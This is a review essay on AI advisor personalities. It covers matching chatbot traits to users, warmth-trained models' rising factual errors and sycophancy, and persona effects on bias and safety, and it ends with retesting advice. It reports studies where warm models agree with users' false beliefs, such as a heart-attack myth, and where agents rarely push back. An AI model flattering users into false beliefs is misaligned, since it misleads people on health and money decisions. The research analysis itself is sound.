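In an early study of advice, *Assessing the Impact of Chatbot-Human Personality Congruence on User Behavior* (Kuhail, Bahja and colleagues, 2024), 54 college students talked to three advising chatbots, one extraverted, one agreeable and one conscientious. Matching made a difference mainly for extraverted students. The "behavior" in the title refers to students' ratings of how much they trusted the chatbots and intended to use them, so the study can't show whether anyone made better academic decisions. The sample was also too small to rule out a benefit for agreeable and conscientious students. If a third of the students fell into each personality group, each group had about 18 people, enough to detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

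### A trip planner with low, medium or high traits

Rahman and Desai asked 150 US adults to plan a one-day summer trip to New York with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent was low on all five personality traits for 50 participants, medium for another 50 and high for the rest. Because the fifth trait was emotional stability rather than neuroticism, the low agent was meant to be anxious as well as careless, unfriendly and reserved. Participants had ten minutes to complete seven steps, from naming their priorities to getting a timed itinerary. They then rated the agent.

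The likeability figures below are medians and the others are means. Intelligence, human-likeness and likeability have five-point scales, and the rest have seven-point scales.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Enjoyment | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Human-likeness | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
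| Likeability | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the medium agent scored higher than the low one on all six ratings, but higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. One participant compared the high agent to "a teenage cheerleader". Because all five traits varied together, the results don't show which traits people objected to.

Nobody judged the itineraries, so the closest measure of performance is the number of people who finished all seven steps in time: 44 with the low agent, 41 with the medium one and 45 with the high one. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that the best-liked agent was also the most useful.

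To study matching, Rahman and Desai calculated how close each participant's profile was to the agent's:

match = 1 − √(sum of squared differences on the five traits) / √80

Participants' traits range from 1 to 5, and the agent's are coded as 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance between the two profiles is √80, so the similarity score runs from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The score correlated with all six ratings (0.23 to 0.30), which looks like good evidence for matching the agent's personality to the user's.

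However, most of that pattern could come from differences between the agents. Participants' average scores were 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. Someone with this profile has a match of 0.80 with the medium agent, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. If everybody prefers the medium agent, higher match scores will go with higher ratings even if similarity has no effect.

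Rahman and Desai checked for this by comparing people who had used the same agent. The match score then explained another 2.5% of the variation in trust (p = 0.049), but it made no statistically significant difference to the other five ratings. One barely significant result in six tests is weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Whether people like an agent similar to themselves

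Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, found a clearer preference for similarity. In their preregistered third experiment, 100 people completed a Big Five questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1. One version's prompt contained the person's own scores, and the other's contained the same scores reversed, so that a 2 for openness, on a scale from −2 to 2, became −2. People felt closer to the version like themselves by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% favoured it.

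This may be partly a preference for pleasant company. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind and reliable, so reversing their scores usually produces an unkind and unreliable chatbot. The mirrored version's messages were more positive than the reversed version's by a full standard deviation. Agreeable people, whose opposites would be the most disagreeable, also preferred the mirrored version more strongly. A better comparison would give each person a second chatbot with another participant's profile, which would be about as pleasant but less similar. The measure of closeness is also flawed, because two of its six statements are directly about whether the chatbot seemed similar or different.

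In Castiello and colleagues' first experiment, participants on average felt closer to a calm chatbot than to an anxious one, which wrote gloomier messages. But anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than calm people did, so pleasantness can't explain all of the results.

Two experiments on extraversion found nearly opposite results. In the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, extraverted people felt closer to an extraverted chatbot than introverts did (a correlation of 0.28), while people's extraversion made no difference to how they felt about an introverted one (0.02). *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) gives the fuller account of the debate experiment with 1,000 people. In that experiment, introverts and extraverts gave the extraverted model similar ratings, but introverts rated the introverted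 model lower than extraverts did for competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. That would matter more in a debate than in a friendly chat, which might explain why the results differ.

Sharing the user's opinion had a much larger effect on ratings than sharing the user's personality. When Eder and colleagues analyzed both kinds of match together, the standardized effect on trust was 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality. A system that adapts to the user could therefore earn trust more easily by agreeing with them than by imitating their personality, which is a bad incentive for an advisor.

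Users can also want different personalities in an advisor without wanting one that matches their own. Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026), in *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, gave Big Five traits to coding agents and found no personality that suited everyone. Users trusted conscientious agents more consistently, but were divided over open and extraverted ones.

### Advertisements made with an AI partner

The largest experiment on matching measured the quality of the finished work rather than the user's opinion of the agent. In October 2024, Ju and Aral had 1,258 people in the US spend 40 minutes making display ads for a think tank's annual report, each with an agent built on GPT-4o. A P2 prompt set each of the agent's five traits to high or low, randomly and independently of the others. This made it possible to separate the effects of the traits, which the comparison of the extroverted and conscientious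 financial advisors did not allow.

The agent worked on the same screen as the person. Every ten seconds, the software sent the model the current ad, the chat and a record of the model's earlier actions. The model then chose to wait, send a message, edit the text, select an image or generate a new one. Only the person could submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI.

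The pairs made 7,266 ads, or nearly six per person. Raters then scored them from 1 to 7 on the quality of the text, the appeal of the image and how likely they would be to click. Each rater saw 40 ads, and each ad received at least three sets of ratings. There were about 1,200 raters. (The paper gives 1,198 in one place and 1,995 in another, but also says that only 1,200 people entered the survey.)

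Averaged over all participants, extraverted agents improved the text (p < 0.05) and conscientious agents made it worse (p < 0.01). Among the financial advisors, the conscientious one had the better average, though that difference could easily be due to chance. An advertisement is supposed to be enthusiastic and need not mention drawbacks, but an investor needs to hear about them. A trait that helps an agent sell could therefore make it a worse advisor.

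The worst pairing was an extraverted person with a conscientious agent (p < 0.001). This result is easy to misread. Ju and Aral's model puts each human trait on a scale from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest) and estimates how much the effect of an agent's trait changes along that scale. For a person with extraversion E, the model implies

effect of a conscientious agent = effect for the least extraverted person + b × E

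where b is negative for this pairing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −0.4 and that switching from a careless agent to a conscientious one improves the most introverted person's ads by 0.1 points. The same switch would then make the most extraverted person's ads worse by 0.3 points. The 0.4 is the difference between those two effects, not between this pairing and an average one. For two people nearer the middle of the scale, at 0.3 and 0.7, the difference would be only 0.16.

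Of the 25 possible pairings, the table lists those with statistically significant effects after Ju and Aral corrected for multiple tests.

| Person high in | Agent high in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Worse text and images, fewer likely clicks |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Better text or images |
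| Conscientiousness | Openness | Better text or images |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Openness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Fewer likely clicks |

In Ju and Aral's results, matching on extraversion or conscientiousness significantly improved the ads, while matching on openness, agreeableness or neuroticism had no significant effect on the ratings. Two pairings of different traits also improved the ads, but six made them worse. Ju and Aral write that pairings of different traits did better than pairings of the same trait, and they take this as support for partners who make up for each other's weaknesses, but their table hardly supports that reading. The results give some support to similarity for extraversion and conscientiousness, but none to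 a general rule.

According to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium AI, which is developing AI personalization. They disclose this in the paper, and they preregistered the main analyses and released their data so others can check how much the results depend on their choices.

### Less pushback as an explanation

Ju and Aral suggest that the worst pairings lacked criticism. An extraverted person is assertive and enthusiastic, and a conscientious agent efficiently carries out that person's plans without questioning whether they are good. A conscientious person with an agreeable agent might have a similar problem. Ju and Aral used an LLM to label the messages in the chat logs, and the figures below are shares of those messages.

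| Pairing | Behaviour of the agent | Agent high in the trait | Agent low in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted person, conscientious agent | Questioning | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| | Supporting | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| Conscientious person, agreeable agent | Pushing back | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| | Taking orders | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Neurotic person, conscientious agent | Pushing back | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| | Taking orders | 11.4% | 10.9% |

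All the differences are in the predicted direction but tiny. A change of one message in a thousand is unlikely to make an ad noticeably worse. Ju and Aral call this analysis exploratory and say their main conclusions don't depend on it.

The explanation also doesn't fit the other pairings well. If conscientious agents harm quality by going along with people, it isn't clear why they improved the work of open and conscientious people. Agreeableness is the trait most closely tied to compliance, so an agreeable agent should have been at least as bad for extraverts as a conscientious one, but pairing extraverts with agreeable agents had no significant effect.

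Another difficulty is that the prompts changed the agents' messages only slightly. Ju and Aral combined features such as exclamation marks, requests for permission and cautious wording into one index per trait. Agents prompted to be high and low in a trait differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on its index. Personality may have influenced the agents' ads more than their chat messages, in which case an analysis of the chat would miss that influence. People's own traits are uncertain too, since the questionnaire had just two items for each.

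Researchers could test the explanation by telling half the agents, whatever their personality, to raise one specific objection to each draft. If a lack of criticism is the problem, this instruction should help extraverts paired with conscientious agents more than it helps other pairs.

### Why making an ad differs from taking advice

An advisor can affect a decision only if the user accepts some of its recommendations, but Ju and Aral's agents could change the ad themselves. A companion paper, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), compared people who had AI partners with people who had human partners. Those with AI partners edited the text directly 73% less and delegated 17% more of the work. Much of an ad's text may therefore have come straight from the model. A conscientious agent could make the text worse by writing dull copy, even if it didn't influence the person's judgment.

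Differences in how much people delegated don't seem to explain the worst pairing's results, though. Only neurotic people paired with a neurotic agent delegated significantly more.

Advertising and advice also persuade different people. A lively advertisement succeeds if it makes a stranger want to click, which benefits the person who made it. When an advisor describes an investment in the same style, it may persuade the user, who bears the loss if the investment is unsuitable. Ratings of an ad's appeal are a reasonable measure of whether it will attract clicks, but a poor guide to whether the same style would lead a user into a bad investment.

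Participants could also submit several ads, so one poor draft mattered little. Someone choosing a pension or a degree course usually makes one choice and lives with it for years. A partner's criticism may be more valuable for such a choice than in a 40-minute session that rewards both quality and quantity. This is a reason to test pairings separately on advice, but not to assume that a pairing that made ads worse would not harm advice.

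### What the field test shows

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 ads on X in 400 campaigns of five ads each. The ads appeared nearly five million times. Ju and Aral assigned different ZIP codes to different campaigns and measured clicks, the cost per click and how much of the report people read afterwards.

Ads with better ratings tended to do better on X, so the ratings reflected more than taste. Published accounts differ on the details. The paper on pairing links better text to a lower cost per click and better images to more clicks. The companion paper links better text to more clicks and longer reading, and finds only an uncertain link between images and cost. MIT Sloan reports that better text brought about 7% more clicks and saved about 30 cents per click.

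None of this shows that personality affects clicks. A pairing might lower quality ratings, and lower ratings might go with fewer clicks, but if the effect on ratings is small, the effect on clicks may be too small to detect. Ju and Aral do not report significantly fewer clicks for ads by extraverts with conscientious agents, the worst-rated pairing.

Ju and Aral did find that ads by neurotic people with neurotic agents received more clicks than the ads' quality ratings would predict (p = 0.036). This is interesting because the same pairing also increased delegation and led to more directive messages. But no other pairing was significant for any of the four outcomes, and they corrected for multiple tests only within each outcome. If no pairing had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be almost one in five.

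Comparing equally rated ads can also mislead, because the pairing affects the ratings. If a poor pairing produces a well-rated ad only when the person is unusually talented, the people behind well-rated ads from good and poor pairings will differ in talent. X also shows each ad to the users its software predicts will respond, so two ads in a campaign may have had different audiences.

The number of ads behind this result is also unclear. The paper says that all 2,000 came from human–AI pairs, but that 651 participants contributed an average of 1.77 ads each, which makes about 1,150. The companion paper describes a test of almost the same size that included ads by pairs of humans. If both papers describe the same test, those ads could account for the difference.

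### A test of matching on decision quality

None of these experiments checked the decisions of matched and mismatched users against a standard fixed in advance. Rahman and colleagues fitted their stock advisor's style to the user and measured decisions, but they had no correct ranking to compare those decisions with and no group with a mismatched advisor.

A better test would use equal numbers of clearly extraverted and clearly introverted people, identified with a longer questionnaire than Ju and Aral's. Each person would rank six stocks for a fictional investor with help from one of four advisors. The advisors would combine high or low extraversion with high or low conscientiousness, and their other three traits would be the same. Experts would rank the stocks beforehand. This design could test both the similarity hypothesis and whether the worst pairing for advertisements is also bad for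 advice.

Equal numbers matter because a generally better advisor can otherwise look like a better match. Suppose the extraverted advisor's users have an average Spearman's rho of 0.30 and the introverted advisor's users 0.20, regardless of their own personality. If 80% of participants are extraverted and the researchers assign advisors at random, the averages are

- matched users: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28
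- mismatched users: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22

Matching has no effect, but it appears to add 0.06 because the sample has unequal numbers of introverts and extraverts. With equal numbers, the matched and unmatched averages are both 0.25. In an uneven sample, the researchers would have to estimate the advisor's effect separately for introverts and extraverts.

The number of people needed depends on how matching affects scores. About 330 would be enough, as in the planner-and-writer experiment, if the extraverted advisor raised extraverts' scores by 0.138 and lowered introverts' scores by the same amount. If it raised extraverts' scores by 0.138 and made no difference to introverts, the experiment would need about 1,300. Testing all 25 pairings would require at least 2,600 because so many tests need a stricter threshold. Testing two or three pairings chosen in advance would be more sensible.

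The advisor should sometimes be wrong, because matching might work by raising trust. In a simple task with two options, suppose the advisor always disagrees with the user's first answer and is right with probability p. If matching makes users accept its advice more often by an amount t, whether the advice is right or wrong, then

change in the share of correct decisions = t × (2p − 1)

With t = 0.15, matching would raise the share of correct decisions by 9 percentage points if the advisor were right 80% of the time. It would make no difference if the advisor were right half the time, and would lower the share by 6 points if the advisor were right 30% of the time. An experiment with only good advice would therefore overstate the benefit of matching.

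Researchers should also compare the matched advisor with one that has a moderate personality and a prompt of similar length. Matching requires a developer to collect and store a personality profile for every user, so it needs to work better than a sensible default. Comparing it only with a mismatched advisor is too weak a test.

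## Side effects: factual errors, agreement with false beliefs and unsafe answers

Making a pension chatbot friendlier may also make it get more tax rules wrong, which its developer probably doesn't expect. Ibrahim and colleagues published detailed evidence of this kind of side effect in *Nature* in April 2026. They trained five language models to sound warmer, and the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed with more of their users' false beliefs.

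### Five models trained to sound warmer

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. All five date from 2024, so newer models might react differently.

The original and warm versions of the models then gave free-text answers to the same 1,625 questions from four sets, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

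| Question set | Questions | Rise in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 500 | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation (MASK) | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the set. The researchers estimated an average rise of 7.4 percentage points after allowing for differences between models and sets. In a summary for the public, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models describe it as a hoax, but a warm one might respond that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

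The researchers also extended some questions with a sentence about the user's mood, relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. The gap between warm and original models was widest when the user sounded sad (11.9 points) and narrowest when the user expressed admiration for the model (5.2 points).

In other versions the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sycophancy explains less than half of that gap, because the warm models also did worse when the user suggested nothing. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the gap across all contexts as 7.6 points without a suggested answer and 11.0 with one, so extra agreement with the user accounts for about 3.4 points.

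Unlike many requests for personal advice, these questions have correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence on personal advice, but it shows a similar pattern, in which the warm models more often sided with users when they shouldn't have.

### Why the abstract says "10 to 30"

According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than most of the averages above. The earlier version of the paper helps explain this range by giving each model's results, averaged over the four question sets. The table shows how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's.

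| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The researchers tested each model in 18 contexts, for a total of 90 combinations of model and context. The gap was at least 10 points in just over a third of them, almost all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B with a sad user who held a false belief. So "10 to 30" describes only the larger gaps. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in a press release for the Oxford Internet Institute that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which fairly describes only the worst case.

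Sadness widened the gap in Qwen-32B and the two Llama models but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so a developer can't assume that a warm advisor will do worst with its saddest users.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter answers (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

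In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and context, the error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. This suggests that training on these conversations was not harmful in itself.

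But the researchers didn't give cold training to Llama-8B or Mistral-Small. Mistral-Small had the largest rise in errors on plain questions, and without that comparison, the rise could be due more to the training process than to warmth. The cold replies were both concise and unemotional, and either quality might have protected accuracy.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and another on the original replies, a control that the first study lacked. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters each and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Their tests included all four question sets from the *Nature* study, but they scored the disinformation set for honesty rather than accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy on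 the other three, in percentage points.

| Model | Trivia: original replies | Trivia: warm replies | Misconceptions: original replies | Misconceptions: warm replies | Medical: original replies | Medical: warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the single questions used for testing. When they trained the models on a smaller dataset that resembled the tests, most of the losses on these three question sets disappeared, even with warm replies.

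Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause of the lost accuracy. This conclusion is convincing for their small models but harder to apply to the larger ones in the *Nature* study, where cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm. The two teams also used different amounts of training data, and Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions. The results suggest that training of any kind can make a small model less accurate, while warmth may do additional damage in some larger ones. Nobody has yet trained a large model on both the original and the warm replies.

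Shi and colleagues' experiment provides less evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, their three models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4% to 6% of cases, so warmth could have made them only slightly worse.

### A warm system prompt

For developers who write trait prompts, the prompting test in the *Nature* study matters more than the training. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt that told them to talk like the user's closest and most supportive friend, but to change only their style. The effects were generally smaller than those of training and varied more between models. The earlier version of the paper gives figures for two of the models. The table shows the change in error rate in percentage points.

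| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | −4.4 | −2.1 | −0.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.3 |

On plain questions, the warm prompt made Llama-70B more accurate and Qwen-32B less accurate. The published paper reports worse results when the user stated a false belief: accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and up to 12 for Llama-70B.

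The warm prompt made both models more sycophantic, even though it helped one of them, Llama-70B, with plain questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama-70B's accuracy fell by 6.4 points without the prompt and by 10.3 points with it. For Qwen-32B, the loss grew from 3.8 points to 9.0. A developer who tested Llama-70B only on plain questions would have thought the prompt was an improvement and missed the increase in sycophancy.

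Shi and colleagues found similar inconsistency with two other models. The warm prompt from the *Nature* study lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. The researchers suspect that the long prompt helped the small Llama model organize its working in mathematics. If so, a long prompt unrelated to warmth might have had the same effect.

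They also tried a prompt that asked for warmth in response to emotional content and directness in response to factual content. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored within about a point of its mathematics score with a plain, unemotional prompt, and got its best trivia score of any prompt they tested. This suggests a developer can avoid some of the errors by telling the advisor when to be warm. None of their prompts solved sycophancy, though. Even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time on the sycophancy test.

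### How far agreeableness stands in for warmth

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to warmth. It includes trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. An agreeable advisor would usually sound warm, but an extraverted one might too, as participants found in the debate experiment by Eder and colleagues. Agreeableness also includes a wish to avoid conflict, which a warm person need not have. For example, a good doctor can be kind while telling a patient that they are wrong.

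The prompts differ in the same way. The warm prompt in the *Nature* study called for empathy, reassurance and informal language, but not for avoiding disagreement. Rahman and Desai's cues for high agreeableness come closer to that, since they include asking permission before correcting someone. An agreeable trait prompt could therefore cause more sycophancy than a warm one, and the results on warmth don't rule this out.

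*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that users' ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.26) with their ratings of its empathy, agreeableness and extraversion. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for just 7% of the variation. An agreeable manner is therefore a poor guide to how sycophantic a chatbot will seem.

Agreeableness might lead to sycophancy only in combination with other traits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes several such combinations. In one, a gentle and flexible character also depends on other people for reassurance and lacks prudence, which is part of conscientiousness. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a developer who wants a kind advisor should also make it careful.

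### Agreeable characters agree more, but less than the default model

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested the link between agreeableness and sycophancy on 13 open models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. They wrote 275 personas, such as a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse and a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling firms. They measured each persona's agreeableness by having the model rate the character on 40 questionnaire items.

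Each persona then received 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asks the model to agree. The model had to say whether it agreed, partly agreed, partly disagreed or disagreed. A persona's sycophancy score is its average over all the prompts, with 1 for agreement, 0.5 for either partial answer and 0 for disagreement.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas had higher sycophancy scores. The correlation ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet in all nine, the personas agreed with users less on average than the same model did as a generic assistant with no persona. The table shows the scores for four of these models and for two that did not follow the pattern.

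| Model | No persona | Less agreeable half of personas | More agreeable half of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Both findings can hold because they answer different questions. One compares personas with each other, and the other compares having a persona with having none. In Llama 3.1 8B, taking on any persona lowered the score a lot, and a more agreeable persona gave back a little of that reduction. The researchers fitted a straight line to the 275 personas:

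sycophancy score = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

Agreeableness runs from 0 to 1, and even at 1 the line predicts a score of 0.24, well below the default of 0.36. For OLMo 3 7B, however, the line predicts 0.20 at an agreeableness of 1, above its default of 0.12, and about 5% of its personas were clearly more sycophantic than the default.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona "grounds" the model by giving it something to base its behaviour on. A therapist or financier has opinions, and the generic assistant may go along with the user because it has none. But the researchers didn't compare the personas with a neutral prompt of similar length, so the extra text might explain part of the drop.

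The study is weak evidence about trait prompts because the personas differed in much more than agreeableness. A therapist and an asset-stripper have different jobs, values and probably politics. Agreement isn't always sycophancy, since a character may share the user's opinion. An agreeable character may also disagree out of kindness, as a sympathetic therapist would with the test user who says that people who talk about their mental health at work want attention. Despite the paper's title, the prompts asked about opinions rather than facts, so the scores can't show whether agreeable personas told more falsehoods. The abstract also gives the largest effect as 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in the tables is 1.28.

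Han and colleagues did use trait prompts, and half of their 12 models were large. They found only a weak and inconsistent link between an agreeable prompt and sycophancy, but their questions had no correct answers either. No study has yet directly tested how an advisor model with an agreeable trait prompt responds when a user states a false belief about money or medicine.

### Prejudice and harmful requests

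Early research on personas and safety focused on offensive language. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gave ChatGPT a wide range of personas, including historical figures, and recorded the insults it produced. As Julius Caesar, for example, ChatGPT called the people of an entire country lazy and corrupt.

Later work looked at individual traits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, used a six-trait scheme called HEXACO, which is similar to the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. They asked three models questions about two people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer, so the correct reply was always "unknown". On their scale, 0 means no bias and 100 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Low agreeableness produced the most bias in all three models:

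| Model | No trait prompt | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1.9 |

These changes are small on a scale of 100, but they present developers with a trade-off. Making an advisor less agreeable might reduce sycophancy but also make it more prejudiced. Similarly, the disagreeable recruiter in the hiring test recommended women least often. Wang and colleagues also note that settings that reduced bias and offensive language could lead to unwanted flattery.

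Warm training did not make models more willing to help with harmful requests in the *Nature* study, where the warm and original models refused them at similar rates. The effect of other personalities on safety depends partly on how the developer creates them. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared describing trait profiles in a prompt with creating the same profiles by directly changing the model's internal activity. In one model, a cooperative and rule-following profile was among the safest when described in a prompt and the riskiest when created by changing internal activity.

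Under prompting, the profiles ranked in a similar order of risk in all four standard models that Li and colleagues tested. With the second approach, the results depended on the model. Most developers use prompts, so this finding matters mainly to those who move a personality from a prompt into the model itself. They can't infer from a safety test of the prompted version whether the new version is safe. Li and colleagues didn't test training, but the same caution seems sensible for it.

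### What to retest after a change of personality

A developer who changes an advisor's personality should test the old and new versions on the same questions, taken from the advisor's subject and with known answers. Each question should come in four forms: plain, with a sad message added, with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and with both. For a pension advisor, the last form might be "I've had an awful month. I can take money out early without a penalty, can't I?"

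A developer also needs to test the old version of the advisor on the emotional questions, because emotion can change a model's answers whatever its personality. Shi and colleagues found that adding emotional messages lowered the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the question. Without testing both versions, the developer could blame the new personality for a problem the advisor already had.

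Small tests will miss effects of the size in the *Nature* study. The original models got about 19% of plain questions wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 7.4 percentage points from that level, a developer would need about 500 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones. The extra errors due to sycophancy are harder to detect because there are fewer of them. A developer can test for them efficiently by picking questions that both versions answer correctly when the user suggests nothing, then counting how many each gets wrong after the user suggests a false answer. Most of the tests in this section used a single message, so the developer should also add a second message in which the user objects to a correct answer, and check whether the advisor changes it.

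Refusals need to be counted separately from errors. The *Nature* study left them out of most of its error rates, but *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that training for warmth changed how often some models refused. Llama-70B's refusals of medical questions fell from 633 to 50, while Mistral-Small's refusals of questions about misconceptions rose from 94 to 261. A medical advisor that starts answering questions it used to refuse may need a new safety review even if its error rate hasn't changed.

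If another LLM marks the advisor's replies for sycophancy, the developer should check that it isn't just penalizing kindness. *FIGS* (2026) describes a way to do this with 50 requests for advice, each with two replies. Both replies open with the same warm sentence and give the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support, while the other endorses the user's view without checking it. If the LLM gives both the same score, it can't detect sycophancy, and if it marks both as sycophantic, it is probably reacting to the warmth.

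Questions with an answer key will not reveal every side effect. An advisor can get each fact right and still leave out a stock's drawbacks, as the extroverted financial advisor tended to do. It can also raise fewer objections to a user's weak draft, as some agents may have done in the advertising experiment. To find such problems, someone has to read a sample of full conversations from both versions, without knowing which is which, and list the warnings each one omitted. The developer should repeat all these tests when the underlying model changes, because the same warm prompt made Llama-70B more accurate on plain questions but Qwen-32B less accurate.
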